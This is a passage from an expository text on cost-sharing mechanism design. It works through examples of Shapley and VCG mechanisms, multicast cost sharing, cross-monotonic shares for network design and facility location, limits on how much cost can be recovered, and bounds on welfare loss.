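No budget-balanced scheme can improve on 5 in the worst case. Suppose the three homes drop out in a random order. Under any such scheme, the prices for the full set add up to 9, so the first home to leave faces an average price of 3. The second faces an average of 4, and the last faces 7. The total averages 14, so at least one order must give 14 or more. To keep the worst case at 14, every order must give exactly 14, and Moulin and Shenker prove that only the Shapley shares achieve this. These shares treat identical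 agents equally, although the proof does not assume fairness.

They also compare this loss with the largest deficit that the efficient VCG mechanism can run. In the village that deficit is 6, the cost of the shared line. With n homes the deficit is still at most 6, while the worst loss under equal shares is

*6 × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)*

The worst-case Shapley welfare loss is 5 for three homes and 6.5 for four, and it grows roughly like the logarithm of n. For any submodular cost function, the Shapley loss is no larger than the VCG deficit when there are two or three agents, but either can be larger when there are more. Someone else must cover a deficit, whereas a welfare loss is a benefit that nobody receives. The worst-case ratio of social costs for the Shapley shares also grows logarithmically.

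Moulin and Shenker point out that the two mechanisms also respond differently to cheaper technology. Suppose the third home could connect for nothing once the other two had done so, cutting the total cost from 9 to 8. If all three values are high, the VCG mechanism would then charge nobody, and its deficit would rise from 6 to 8. An operator who had to cover the deficit would be better off keeping the old technology. Under equal shares, the price for three homes would fall to 8/3, and welfare could not go down.

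### Costs that rise as more people join

Suppose instead that the network becomes congested, so that the first connection costs 1, the second 2 and the third 3. Such costs are supermodular, meaning that an agent adds at least as much to the cost of a larger set as to that of a smaller one. A lone home pays 1, so under cross-monotonic prices it cannot pay more than 1 in a group, and three homes would cover at most 3 of their total cost of 6. Brenner and Schäfer note in *Cooperative Cost Sharing via Incremental Mechanisms* (2009) that Moulin mechanisms unavoidably recover costs poorly in many problems with supermodular costs.

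Equal division would cover the cost, but it is not even strategy-proof here. Suppose two homes each value a connection at 1.25. A home pays 1 if it connects alone and 1.5 if both connect, so the mechanism can connect at most one of them. A home left out could bid high enough to guarantee itself a connection. The other home would not pay 1.5, so the home that overbid would connect alone, pay 1 and gain 0.25.

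The alternative is to approach the homes in a fixed order and offer each a connection at the amount it would add to the cost. Suppose three homes have values of 1.5, 1.8 and 2.5. Home 1 accepts a price of 1, home 2 turns down a price of 2, and home 3 accepts the same price. Homes 1 and 3 pay a total of 3, which is the cost of connecting two homes.

A home can lower a later home's price only by giving up its own connection. Doing so makes it worse off, provided the mechanism turns away homes that bid exactly their price. If the mechanism connected those homes, they could give up their connections without losing anything. A home that overbids in order to join can never lower a later home's price.

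Moulin shows that, when both marginal costs and users' effects on one another's costs are increasing, requiring resistance to coalitions leads to a family of such methods. They hand out one unit at a time at marginal cost, with users taking turns in an order fixed in advance. According to Moulin and Shenker, if each user wants only one unit, essentially only the incremental schemes remain. They consider this a drawback because the designer can no longer treat equals equally. In the example, homes 1 and 3 cost the same to serve, but home 3 pays twice as much because it comes later in the order.

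### Sharing the cost of a multicast tree

Computer scientists began studying these mechanisms as a way to charge for internet broadcasts. In multicast transmission, the source of a film sends a single copy along a tree of links, and routers duplicate it wherever the tree branches. Feigenbaum, Papadimitriou and Shenker (2001), in *Sharing the Cost of Multicast Transmissions*, assume that each user has a fixed path from the source and that each link has a fixed cost however many people use it. The cost of serving a set of users is the total cost of the links on their paths.

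These costs are submodular because a new user adds only the cost of the links on their path that nobody else is using, and there are fewer such links when the audience is larger. The village is a simple case, with one shared link that costs 6 and a separate link to each home that costs 1.

Here, the Shapley shares split the cost of each link equally among the users who receive the film through it, because the first of these users in the random order of arrival pays for the whole link, and each is equally likely to be first. *Cost-Sharing mechanisms for Network Design* (Leonardi, 2008) shows a tree in which every link costs 1. One user's path has three links, the first used by three people, the second by two and the third by that user alone, so the user pays 1/3 + 1/2 + 1.

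Suppose a link that costs 6 runs from the source to user 1's router, and a second link that costs 4 continues from there to a router shared by users 2 and 3. If all three receive the film, user 1 pays 2, and users 2 and 3 pay 2 + 2 = 4 each. Suppose users 1, 2 and 3 value the film at 7, 6 and 3.5. User 3 drops out, which raises the prices to 3 for user 1 and 3 + 4 = 7 for user 2. User 2 then drops out, and user 1 gets the film alone for 6.

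### Computing the outcome over the network

In this setting, the information the mechanism needs is spread across the network. Users report their values to their own routers, and only the routers at either end of a link know its cost. Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore ask how many messages the routers must exchange.

One round of the Shapley mechanism takes two passes through the tree. On the way up to the source, each router reports how many users remain below it. On the way down, each router receives the price accumulated so far, adds an equal share of the cost of the link above it and passes the total down. Users who cannot afford their price drop out, and the routers repeat both passes. If only one user leaves in each round, a tree with n nodes and p users can need on the order of n × p messages, and some links carry at least p of them.

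The VCG mechanism needs only one message in each direction on every link. Each router first sends up the welfare of its part of the tree, which is the total value of the users at that router, plus the welfare of any branches below worth serving, minus the cost of the link above. The routers then pass down the lowest welfare on the path from the source. A user who receives the film pays the amount by which their value exceeds the lowest welfare on their path, or nothing if it does not.

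In the village with values of 6, 5 and 2, the homes' own links have welfare of 5, 4 and 1, and the shared line has welfare of 5 + 4 + 1 − 6 = 4. The lowest welfare on each home's path is 4, 4 and 1, respectively. The homes therefore pay 6 − 4 = 2, 5 − 4 = 1 and 2 − 1 = 1, which are the same VCG payments as before.

Feigenbaum and colleagues give evidence that no algorithm can do much better for the Shapley mechanism. They consider a chain of n links with one user at each router along the way and n users at the far end. Suppose the users along the way have very high values, while those at the far end drop out one at a time. To confirm that the far-end users drop out, the routers have to compare each one's value with a different weighted sum of the link costs. Because the values and the costs are on opposite sides of the last link, these comparisons require n messages across it. Similar arguments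 for the other links give a total on the order of n² messages. The proof covers algorithms in which every message is a weighted sum of numbers the router already has, which includes both of the algorithms above.

They conclude that only the VCG mechanism is practical for large audiences. Their objection to the Shapley mechanism applies only when communication is limited, since a single computer with all the bids and link costs could compute either outcome quickly. The VCG mechanism is also open to collusion and may collect nothing from the audience.

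The difficulty goes beyond the Shapley shares. *Approximate Budget Balanced Mechanisms with Low Communication Costs* (Bläser, 2004) cites a 2002 result by Feigenbaum and other co-authors on symmetric mechanisms, which treat users alike if the path between them costs nothing. Any symmetric mechanism that balances the budget, is strongly group strategy-proof and meets the three basic requirements must send on the order of p bits over on the order of n links.

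Bläser reduces the communication by giving up exact budget balance. His mechanism is still strongly group strategy-proof, and the number of messages on each link grows only as a power of the logarithm of n, but users can pay up to order log n times the true cost. He shows that an earlier mechanism by Archer and colleagues does better on trees whose height also grows no faster than a power of log n. With suitable settings, it needs similarly few messages, and the ratio of payments to cost approaches one as the network grows.

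## Cost shares for trees, forests and facilities

In the multicast mechanisms, every user has a fixed path to the source. A designer who can choose the routes may find a cheaper network for each set of users, but the cost of the cheapest network is usually not submodular.

Suppose three homes can connect to a root, the point where the service enters the village, through three junction boxes. Each box can serve a different pair of homes. Linking a box to the root costs 1, and linking a home to a box costs another 1. Connecting one home costs 2, and connecting any two costs 3 because they can share a box. Connecting all three costs 5 because they need a second box. Home 3 therefore adds 1 to the cost of serving home 1, but 2 to the cost of serving homes 1 and 2.

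With these costs, no cross-monotonic prices can recover the full amount. Any two homes on their own pay at most 3 in total, and they cannot pay more once the third joins. Adding up the three pairs counts each home twice, so the three homes together pay at most 9/2 = 4.5.

For most of these problems, finding the cheapest network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm always finds it quickly when the network is large. The mechanism therefore builds a network that may cost more than the cheapest one.

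For both reasons, researchers relax budget balance. Payments may not exceed the cost of the cheapest network for the agents served, and they must cover a guaranteed fraction, called the cost recovery factor, of the cost of the network the mechanism builds. Most papers state the inverse of this factor, so a "2-budget-balanced" method has a factor of 1/2. The Moulin mechanism remains strongly group strategy-proof with any cross-monotonic shares, so researchers look for such shares with a high factor.

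### Charges that grow until they pay for a link

Most known constructions rely on linear programming, the minimisation of a linear cost subject to linear constraints. Every such problem has a dual, which is a corresponding maximisation problem. By weak duality, the value of any solution to the dual is at most the value of any solution to the original problem.

Wheatley (2007), in *Cross-monotonic Cost Sharing Methods for Network Design Games*, explains the constraints for a network. If a group U of points contains a home that needs a connection but not the root, the network must include at least one link leading out of U. The dual gives each such group a charge y(U), which cannot be negative. For each link, the charges of all the groups it leads out of may add up to at most the link's cost. For any network F that connects everyone, this gives

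*total of all charges ≤ Σ over links in F of (charges of the groups the link leads out of) ≤ cost of F*

The first inequality holds because F has at least one link out of every group. The charges therefore add up to no more than the cost of the cheapest network, even if nobody knows what that network is. If the agents pay these charges, their total payments stay within the limit.

A primal-dual algorithm builds the network and sets the charges at the same time. All charges start at zero and grow at a steady rate. Once the charges on a link add up to its cost, the algorithm can build the link and merge the groups that the link connects. If the finished network never costs more than β times the total charges, the recovery factor is at least 1/β. These charges are not always cross-monotonic, and most of the design effort goes into making them so.

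### Spanning trees and Steiner trees

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest tree that connects a set of homes to the root using only direct links between these points. Suppose homes a and b are each at distance 4 from the root r and distance 2 from each other. The cheapest tree links either home to the root and the two homes to each other, at a cost of 4 + 2 = 6.

Under one simple rule, each home pays for the first link on its path to the root r. If the tree runs from r to b to a, home a pays 2 and home b pays 4. If home c joins, at distance 3 from both r and a and 4.5 from b, the cheapest tree runs from r to c to a to b, and home a pays 3 instead of 2. Gupta, Srinivasan and Tardos (2008), in *Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for Network Design*, point out that this rule balances the budget and gives no group a reason to leave, but is not cross-monotonic.

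Kamal Jain and Vijay Vazirani found a cross-monotonic rule in 2001, and Gupta, Srinivasan and Tardos also credit Kent and Skorin-Kapov with one. At time t, two points belong to the same group if a chain of links, each no longer than t, joins them. Every group that does not yet include the root pays at rate 1, split equally among its homes. If sⱼ(t) is the number of homes in home j's group, then

*share of j = ∫ 1/sⱼ(t) dt, from time 0 until j's group reaches the root*

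*Cross-Monotonic Cost Sharing Methods for Connected Facility Location Games* (Leonardi and Schäfer, 2004) describes the same shares using an algorithm that replaces each link with two one-way links, each at the full cost. The charges to a and b for the link between them then apply to different one-way links, so both charges can reach 2.

In the example with two homes, each pays at rate 1 until time 2, when the link between them merges them into one group. The group then pays at rate 1, or 1/2 per home, until it reaches the root at time 4. Each home pays 2 + 1 = 3, and the total is 6, the cost of the tree. Home a alone would pay at rate 1 until time 4, for a total of 4.

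With home c present, a and b again merge at time 2, but all three reach the root at time 3. Homes a and b now pay 2.5 each and c pays 3, for a total of 8, which is again the cost of the cheapest tree.

The shares always add up to the cost of the cheapest tree because each link of length t in that tree reduces the number of paying groups by one at time t. This ends one stream of payments that has run at rate 1 since time 0 and so totals t. The shares are cross-monotonic because a new home can only enlarge the groups. Each existing home then splits the charge with at least as many others at every moment, and its group reaches the root no later than before.

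A network can also use intermediate points such as junction boxes. The cheapest tree that may do so is called a Steiner tree. Suppose a possible junction is at distance 3 from the root and 1 from each of homes a and b. A tree through the junction costs 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so shares of 3 each, which total 6, would now exceed the cost of the cheapest network.

Halving the shares solves this problem. A walk around the cheapest Steiner tree that uses each link once in each direction visits every home and costs twice as much as the tree. Skipping the junctions and any repeated visits cannot raise the cost, and the remaining route contains a spanning tree. The minimum spanning tree therefore costs at most twice as much as the cheapest Steiner tree. The mechanism can build the minimum spanning tree and charge half the Jain–Vazirani shares, which recovers half of that tree's cost without exceeding the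 cost of the cheapest Steiner tree. In the example, each home pays 1.5, and together they cover 3 of the spanning tree's cost of 6.

### Joining pairs of points

In the Steiner forest problem, each agent wants to connect its own pair of points, for example two offices. The pairs need not share a common root, so the cheapest solution may consist of several separate trees.

The standard primal-dual algorithm, by Agrawal, Klein and Ravi, starts with each endpoint as its own group. Each group spreads outwards at speed 1 and pays at rate 1 as long as it contains one endpoint of some pair but not the other. When two such groups meet, the algorithm builds a path between them and merges them. It stops when it has connected every pair.

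Splitting each group's payments equally among the endpoints still waiting to reach their partners is not cross-monotonic, because a new pair can help an existing pair finish early, and the existing pair then stops sharing payments with others.

Suppose pair A wants to join positions 4 and 10 on a street, and pair B wants to join 0 and 14. Each endpoint of A meets the nearest endpoint of B at time 2, and the two share the charges until time 3, when the two merged groups meet in the middle. Each endpoint has then paid 2 + 0.5, so each pair pays 5. If pair C is added at positions 6 and 8, the four inner endpoints have all met by time 1, so A and C stop paying. The endpoints of B have to cover the remaining distance alone and stop only at time 3, so B pays 6 instead of 5.

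Könemann, Leonardi and Schäfer solve this problem in *A Group-Strategyproof Mechanism for Steiner Forests* by fixing in advance how long each pair pays. The "death time" of a pair is half the shortest distance between its endpoints, which is how long they would take to meet if no other pairs were present. Both endpoints keep paying until then, even if they have already met. A group keeps growing as long as any of its endpoints is still alive, and the living endpoints split the charge equally.

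The death times on the street are 3 for A, 7 for B and 1 for C. The two rules give these payments:

| Rule | Pairs present | A pays | B pays | C pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop once joined | A and B | 5 | 5 | – | 10 |
| Stop once joined | A, B and C | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Fixed death times | A and B | 5 | 9 | – | 14 |
| Fixed death times | A, B and C | 3.5 | 8.5 | 2 | 14 |

With fixed death times, C's arrival lowers the payments of both A and B. More generally, a new pair never raises an existing endpoint's payment, because adding a pair cannot make any group smaller at any moment. Each endpoint therefore shares the charge with at least as many living endpoints as before, over the same fixed period.

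To establish the recovery factor, Könemann and colleagues first show that the charges cover at least half the cost of the forest. The main idea is that in every group still growing at time t, the charges so far are at least t more than half the cost of the links already built. When two of these groups meet, the path between them costs at most 2t, so one group's surplus covers half the path's cost and the other group's surplus remains. Agrawal, Klein and Ravi's proof also covers the case in which a growing group meets one that has stopped.

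It is harder to show that the charges never exceed the cost of the cheapest forest. Weak duality does not apply directly, because a group may keep paying after all its pairs are complete, when it no longer needs a link to the points outside it. On the street, B's endpoints pay a total of 4 after everyone has met. In another example, an even number n of points form a ring with links of cost 1, and n − 1 agents each want to connect the same point to a different one of the others. The death-time charges total 3n/4 − 1/2, but the usual dual is at most n/2.

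Könemann and colleagues first proved the limit directly. In *From Primal-Dual to Cost Shares and Back*, Könemann, Leonardi and colleagues then found a different linear program whose dual does allow these charges. It attributes each group's charge to the pair in the group with the latest death time, considering only incomplete pairs if there are any.

Take one tree of the cheapest forest, and let w and w′ be the pair in it with the latest death time, d. Consider the charges attributed to the pairs in this tree. Three sources can cover them:

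- each link on the tree's path between w and w′ covers half of every charge on a group it leads out of;
- every other link in the tree covers such charges in full;
- w and w′ each cover half of the charges attributed to their own pair on groups that contain them.

Together these cover every charge. If a group contains only one of w and w′, at least one path link leads out of it and covers half the charge, and the endpoint inside covers the other half. If a group contains both, each covers half. If it contains neither, either the path enters and leaves it or another link of the tree leads out.

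The links cover at most the cost of the tree minus half the cost of the path. The two endpoints cover at most d/2 each, because each belongs to only one group at a time and the charges attributed to their pair stop at time d. Since d is half the shortest distance between w and w′, it is at most half the cost of the path. The total charge is therefore at most the cost of the tree.

The recovery factor is 1/2, the same as for Steiner trees. The original paper doubles the shares so that they cover the full cost of the forest, but their total may then reach twice the minimum cost. The journal version, *A group-strategyproof cost sharing mechanism for the steiner forest game* (Koenemann, Leonardi and colleagues, 2008), also proves that no cross-monotonic method can guarantee more than 1/2, even for Steiner trees.

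The longer payment periods usually make the forest more expensive than the one the standard algorithm builds, but the worst-case guarantee is the same. They can also raise much more money. If k pairs are nested along a chain of links that cost 1 each, the cheapest forest costs 2k − 1. The standard charges add up to k, while the death-time charges recover the full cost.

Wheatley applies death times to edge cover, where the chosen links must touch every participating point, and again obtains a factor of 1/2. For the problem of connecting points in even-sized groups, he proves that the shares recover half the cost but only conjectures that they stay below the minimum cost.

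### Facilities and ghost shares

In the facility location problem, homes connect to facilities such as local exchanges. Opening facility i costs fᵢ, and connecting home j to it costs the distance c(i, j). The designer chooses which facilities to open.

Leonardi describes a standard primal-dual algorithm for this problem. Every home's charge rises at rate 1. Once a home's charge exceeds its distance to a facility, the home offers the excess towards that facility's opening cost. It can make offers to several facilities at once. When the offers to a facility add up to its opening cost, the facility opens, the homes that have reached it connect, and their charges stop rising. A home that reaches a facility after it has opened connects immediately.

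This rule has the same flaw as the standard forest algorithm. Suppose a street has two possible facilities, at positions 0 and 4, each costing 4 to open. Home 1 is at position 2 and home 2 is at position 6. At time 4, each home is offering 2 to the facility at position 4, which opens, so each home pays 4.

If home 3 joins at position 0, then at time 3 it offers 3 to the facility next to it and home 1 offers 1. This facility opens, and both homes' shares stop rising. Home 1's offer to the other facility therefore stays at 1, so home 2 has to offer 3 instead of 2 and pays 5 instead of 4.

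In 2003, Martin Pál and Éva Tardos solved this problem with what they called a ghost process. A home's payment stops growing when it first reaches an open facility, but its "ghost" keeps growing and making offers to other facilities. In the example, homes 1 and 3 still pay 3 each. By time 4, home 1's ghost is offering 2 to the facility at position 4, so home 2 pays 4 as before.

Let tᵢ be the time when the ghosts' offers to facility i add up to fᵢ. Home j's share is then

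*αⱼ = the smallest value, over all facilities i, of max(tᵢ, c(i, j))*

A new home can only make tᵢ earlier, and it doesn't change any distances, so these shares are cross-monotonic.

The shares also add up to no more than the cost of the cheapest solution. Home j's share exceeds its distance to facility i by at most the amount its ghost was offering at time tᵢ. For any group of homes that uses facility i, the total excess is therefore at most the opening cost fᵢ, so their shares add up to at most fᵢ plus their distances to the facility.

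Because ghost offers are not real payments, the mechanism cannot afford to open every facility that the ghosts would open. Leonardi and Schäfer, who extend the method, explain that the mechanism opens facility i at time tᵢ only if no facility within distance 2tᵢ is already open. In the example, it opens the facility at position 0 at time 3. It does not open the facility at position 4 at time 4, because the open facility is 4 away, within the distance limit of 8. Home 2 therefore connects to the facility at position 0. The solution costs 4 + 2 + 6 = 12, of which the homes pay 3 + 4 + 3 = 10.

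The guaranteed factor is 1/3. Suppose home j's ghost reaches facility i at time αⱼ, but the mechanism has not opened i. Some open facility must then be within 2tᵢ ≤ 2αⱼ of i, so home j is within αⱼ + 2αⱼ = 3αⱼ of an open facility.

Each home whose ghost helped fund an open facility offered tᵢ minus its distance from the facility. These homes must cover the opening cost and their own connections, which together cost exactly tᵢ per home. The selection rule ensures that tᵢ is at most 3αⱼ for each of these homes, and that no home helps fund two open facilities. The whole solution therefore costs at most three times the total shares.

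No cross-monotonic method can guarantee a better factor for this problem. Researchers have since developed cross-monotonic shares for many variants, including the one in *A cross-monotonic cost-sharing scheme for the concave facility location game*.

### Renting or buying links

A link with unlimited capacity may be too expensive if only a few users share it. In the single-source rent-or-buy problem, every home needs a path to the root. The designer can rent a link at its basic cost for each home that uses it, or buy it for M times the basic cost and let any number of homes use it. Buying is worthwhile when at least M homes share the link. If M = 1, the problem is the Steiner tree problem.

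Pál and Tardos also applied ghosts to this problem. A ball grows around each home, and when M balls overlap at some point, that point becomes a local hub. The hubs then grow towards one another and the root, as the groups do in a Steiner tree algorithm, and the homes connected to them share the cost. The factor is only 1/15.

Leonardi and Schäfer raised it to almost 1/4 with a simpler method based on Gupta, Kumar and Roughgarden's 2003 randomised algorithm. The algorithm marks each home with probability 1/M and buys a spanning tree that joins the marked homes to the root. Each unmarked home rents a path to the nearest marked home, or to the root if that is closer. Marked homes pay M times their Jain–Vazirani shares, and unmarked homes pay their own rent. The average cost over all markings is at most four times the minimum cost, so each home's final share is a quarter of its average payment.

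Take homes a and b again, at distance 4 from the root and 2 from each other, and let M = 2. The four possible markings are equally likely:

| Marked homes | a pays | b pays | Network cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| a only | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| b only | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| both | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Each home pays 5 on average, so its share is 5/4 = 1.25. If home a were alone, it would pay 4 or 8 with equal probability, so its share would be 6/4 = 1.5.

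The shares are cross-monotonic because a new home does not affect whether the others are marked. If the new home is marked, it can only lower the others' shares of the tree or shorten the paths they rent. If it is unmarked, the others' payments stay the same.

A single run can produce a network that costs much more than average, so the mechanism repeats the algorithm until it is very likely to have found one that costs at most 1 + ε times the average, for any chosen ε > 0. The factor is then 1/(4(1 + ε)). However, the number of possible markings doubles with each additional home, and Leonardi and Schäfer found no fast way to compute the average shares.

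Gupta, Srinivasan and Tardos independently had the same idea and solved this problem. They use random markings that are independent for any small number of homes but not for all of them together. This leaves so few possible markings that a computer can average over all of them in reasonable time. They choose the markings so that a newcomer still doesn't affect which other homes are marked, which keeps the shares cross-monotonic. The factor falls slightly to 1/4.6, or about 22%, compared with about 7% for Pál and Tardos's method.

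Rent-or-buy includes the Steiner tree problem, so its factor cannot exceed 1/2 for cross-monotonic shares in general. The factor of 1/4.6 is well below that limit, whereas the factors for Steiner forests and facility location already match their limits.

### Opening costs, larger customers and outside connections

The rent-or-buy methods assume that hubs can be anywhere and cost nothing to open. In connected facility location, only certain sites can have facilities, each with its own opening cost, and a tree of bought links must join the open facilities. Leonardi and Schäfer extend the ghost process to this problem by giving each home j three shares. The first, αⱼ, is the time its ball takes to reach a hub, the second, αⱼ′, also includes a charge for the tree, and the third, αⱼ″, is its facility location share. The home pays

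*(3/10)αⱼ + (1/5)αⱼ′ + (3/10)αⱼ″*

The first and third shares each add up to at most the minimum cost, and the second to at most twice that. Total payments are therefore at most 3/10 + 2/5 + 3/10 = 1 times the minimum cost. The mechanism's solution costs at most the sum of 9αⱼ + 6αⱼ′ + 9αⱼ″ over all homes, which is 30 times what they pay, so the factor is 1/30.

In *Pricing Tree Access Networks with Connected Backbones*, Goyal, Gupta and colleagues use ghosts for a version of rent-or-buy in which each customer is a company with several sites to connect. Their shares recover at least 1/41 of the cost but can total as much as twice the minimum cost. Halving them to meet the usual limit would reduce the guarantee to 1/82.

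In prize-collecting problems, the provider can serve an agent individually at a fixed price instead of including them in the shared network. For a Steiner forest, this might mean buying a connection between the agent's two offices from another company. Gupta, Könemann and colleagues give a general method for adapting Moulin mechanisms to these problems, and the method works especially well with primal-dual shares. They apply it to submodular costs, facility location and Steiner forests, and describe the budget balance as essentially the best possible. The limits of 1/2 for forests and 1/3 for facilities still apply, because the problem is the same as the original one when outside prices are so high that the provider never uses them.

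## How much cost can be recovered and how much welfare is lost

Suppose a service costs 1 for any one or two of three agents, and 2 for all three. As in the example with three junction boxes, cross-monotonic prices limit how much each pair can pay. The limit here is 1, so the three agents pay at most 3/2 in total. The provider loses at least a quarter of the cost, compared with a tenth in that example.

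Other cost functions lead to much larger shortfalls. Prices high enough to cover the cost can also reduce welfare by turning away agents whom it would be efficient to serve.

### The core

A division of the cost is in the core if no group of agents pays more than it would cost to serve that group on its own. Cross-monotonic prices whose total never exceeds the cost are always in the core. In the three-agent example, the core condition is enough to cause the shortfall, because it limits each pair's total payment to 1.

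*Cost Sharing Schemes* (Immorlica and Sabharwal, 2005) explains how much the core can recover in set cover problems, where certain sets of agents are for sale at fixed prices and the provider must buy enough of them to include everyone it serves. The three-agent costs arise if each pair is for sale at 1. If the provider could buy half a set for half the price, it would buy half of each pair. Each agent would then belong to two half-sets, and the total cost would be 3/2.

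This equals the most that the three agents can pay, and the two amounts are equal in every set cover problem. Payments are in the core exactly when the members of each set for sale together pay at most its price. This condition is sufficient because the cheapest way to serve a group is to buy some collection of sets, and the group pays at most the total price of that collection. These limits on payments are the constraints of the dual linear program, so the most the core can recover is the lowest cost the provider could achieve by buying fractions of sets.

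### Why cross-monotonic prices recover less than the core

*Limitations of cross-monotonic cost-sharing schemes* (Immorlica, Mahdian and Mirrokni, 2008) introduced a technique that gives stricter limits than the core does. It is easiest to follow for edge cover, where the agents are sites in a network, each possible link costs 1, and every participating site needs at least one link. With three sites, any two of which can be linked, the costs are the same as in the example above.

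According to Immorlica and Sabharwal, payments in the core can always recover at least two-thirds of the cost of an edge cover, but cross-monotonic prices cannot guarantee more than half. The proof uses two groups of n sites, with a possible link between every two sites in different groups and none within a group.

1. Serving one left site and one right site takes one link, so the two pay at most 1 between them. Averaged over all such pairs, the sites on at least one side pay at most 1/2 each. Call that side the left.
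2. Pick a right site v at random, and serve v together with all n left sites. No link can reach two left sites, so the cost is n.
3. Site v pays at most 1, the cost of serving it alone. Each left site pays at most what it would pay if only it and v took part. On average over the choice of v, the left sites therefore pay at most n/2 in total.
4. The average total payment is at most 1 + n/2, so for at least one choice of v the scheme collects no more than that.

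With 100 sites on each side, the scheme recovers at most 51 of a cost of 100, and this fraction approaches 1/2 as the number of sites on each side grows.

The core alone would allow full recovery here, by charging each left site 1 and v nothing. If the provider instead serves one left site with all the right sites, full recovery requires the right sites to pay 1 each. If it serves only one left site and one right site, cross-monotonicity would require each to pay at least 1, because each pays 1 in some larger set, but serving the two costs only 1. The core imposes no such requirement, because it applies to each served set separately.

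A computer can find the cheapest edge cover quickly, so computing power is not the obstacle. The proof relies only on the prices being cross-monotonic and never exceeding the cost, so it applies no matter how long they take to compute.

### Limits for facilities, trees and covers

For facility location, the limit is 1/3. The proof divides the homes into groups. For every way of picking one home from each group, there is a possible facility at distance 1 from those homes and distance 3 from all the others. Each facility costs 3 to open.

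In an example with 100 groups of 10,000 homes each, the homes served are all those in one random group and one random home from each of the other 99 groups. The cheapest solution opens one facility at a cost of 3. This facility is at distance 1 from the 99 homes and from one home in the full group, and the other 9,999 homes in that group connect at distance 3. The total cost is 3 + 100 + 3 × 9,999 = 30,100.

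The 99 homes pay at most 102, the cost of serving them alone. Each home in the full group pays at most what it would pay if it were the only one from its group. Serving the resulting 100 homes, one from each group, would cost 103, or 1.03 each on average. The full group therefore pays at most 10,300 on average, so the total is at most 10,402 on average, or about 35% of the cost. With more groups and much larger ones, this fraction approaches 1/3.

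Könemann and colleagues adapt this network to prove the limit of 1/2 for Steiner trees. Each facility becomes a junction with a link of cost 3 to the root. Once the first 100 homes are connected, each further home can join for 2 instead of 3, by linking to a junction it shares with the 99 homes and linking that junction to one of them. The total cost falls to 3 + 100 + 2 × 9,999 = 20,101. Payments are still limited to 10,402, now about 52% of the cost.

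Könemann and colleagues average the scheme over every rearrangement of the homes within their groups instead of choosing homes at random. Homes in the same group therefore pay the same amount. Their result also covers schemes that take exponential time. Before their proof, the strictest known limit for Steiner trees was 8/9, from a linear program.

These networks are very artificial. The one with 100 groups has 10,000^100 possible facilities. The limits show what a scheme can guarantee for every network, and a scheme may recover much more of the cost on an ordinary one.

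In set cover problems, the cost-recovery guarantee is close to zero. Suppose there are 100 groups of 100 agents, and any set with exactly one agent from each group can be bought for 1. Serving all of one group and one agent from every other group costs 100, because each set includes only one member of the full group. The 99 agents from the other groups pay at most 1 in total. Members of the full group each pay at most 1/100 on average, because 100 agents from different groups would share a cost of 1. The provider therefore recovers at most 2 of the 100.

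Könemann and colleagues report that the limit for set cover is on the order of 1/n for n agents, while Roughgarden and Sundararajan give it as 1/√k for k agents. The difference may depend on whom they count. In the example, the provider serves only 199 of 10,000 potential users.

In both papers, the limit for vertex cover is around one over the cube root of the number of agents. Each agent in this problem is a link, and the provider must install equipment at at least one end of it.

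The schemes already described for edge cover, facility location, Steiner trees and Steiner forests all reach these limits.

A provider that only has to prevent individual manipulation can avoid the shortfall. In the three-agent example, it could offer the service to the agents in a fixed order and charge each the amount they add to the cost. If all three accept, they pay 1, 0 and 1, which covers the full cost of 2. No agent can change their own price, so the mechanism is strategy-proof.

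But a coalition can manipulate the mechanism. Suppose the agents' values are 1, 2 and 0.5. Agent 1 faces a price of 1, so it is indifferent between being served and not, and it can help another agent without losing anything, whichever way the mechanism breaks the tie. If the mechanism serves agent 1, agent 2 pays nothing and agent 3 turns down a price of 1. If agent 1 dropped out, agent 3 could join for free. If the mechanism turns agent 1 away, agent 2 pays 1, and agent 1 could reduce that to zero by bidding more.

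### Agents who drop out one after another

Prices that cover the full cost can still cause a large loss of welfare. Suppose a good costs 1 however many agents use it, and n agents value it at just below 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n. If they split the cost equally, the price starts at 1/n, which is just above the lowest value, so that agent drops out. The price for the remaining agents then rises to just above the next lowest value, and this repeats until nobody is served.

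The social cost is then the sum of the agents' values, which is almost

*Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n*

If the mechanism had served everyone, the social cost would have been 1. The sum Hₙ, called the harmonic number, is roughly the natural logarithm of n plus 0.58. It is about 2.1 for four agents and 5.2 for 100.

Under the incremental scheme, the social cost can be almost n, because every agent may value the good at just below 1 and refuse to pay for it alone.

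*Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms* (Roughgarden and Sundararajan, 2009) also expresses these results in terms of welfare. When agents share the cost of this good equally, the welfare loss is at most Hₙ − 1 times the cost of the best outcome. This bound is informative when the benefits are large, but much less so when the best outcome is barely worth its cost. For 100 agents, if the best outcome's welfare is ten times its cost, the mechanism achieves at least 58% of that welfare.

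### Summability

The same calculation works for any cross-monotonic scheme. Roughgarden and Sundararajan add the agents in a set S one at a time and record what each pays on joining. A scheme is α-summable if, for every set and every order, these amounts add up to at most α times the cost of serving the set:

*ξ(i₁, {i₁}) + ξ(i₂, {i₁, i₂}) + … + ξ(iₖ, S) ≤ α × C(S)*

Here iⱼ is the agent who joins in position j, and k is the number of agents in S. With equal shares in the village, the three homes pay 7, 4 and 3 when they join. These shares add up to 14 and the cost is 9, so α is 14/9, or about 1.56.

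An α-summable scheme can have a social cost α times the minimum. The worst case uses the set S and joining order for which the sum of the prices agents pay on joining is largest relative to the cost C(S). Each agent in S has a value just below the price they pay on joining, and all other agents have values of zero. If all prices are positive, everyone drops out in the reverse order, and the social cost is almost α × C(S), whereas serving S would have cost C(S).

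Roughgarden and Sundararajan prove that the outcome is never worse than this as long as the prices cover the full cost. Let S be the set that the mechanism serves and S* the set with the lowest social cost. When the mechanism turns away a member of S*, that agent's value is below the price offered. The members of S* who stay longer are all still present, so by cross-monotonicity the price would be at least as high if only they and the agent were present. If one adds the agents back in reverse order of departure, each rejected agent's value is therefore at most that agent's term in the summability sum for S*.

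The other terms in this sum belong to members of S* whom the mechanism serves, and are at least as large as what those members pay. Agents in S but not in S* pay at most their values. Since the payments cover the cost of serving S, the mechanism's social cost is at most α × C(S*) plus the values of everyone outside S*. This total is at most α times the minimum social cost.

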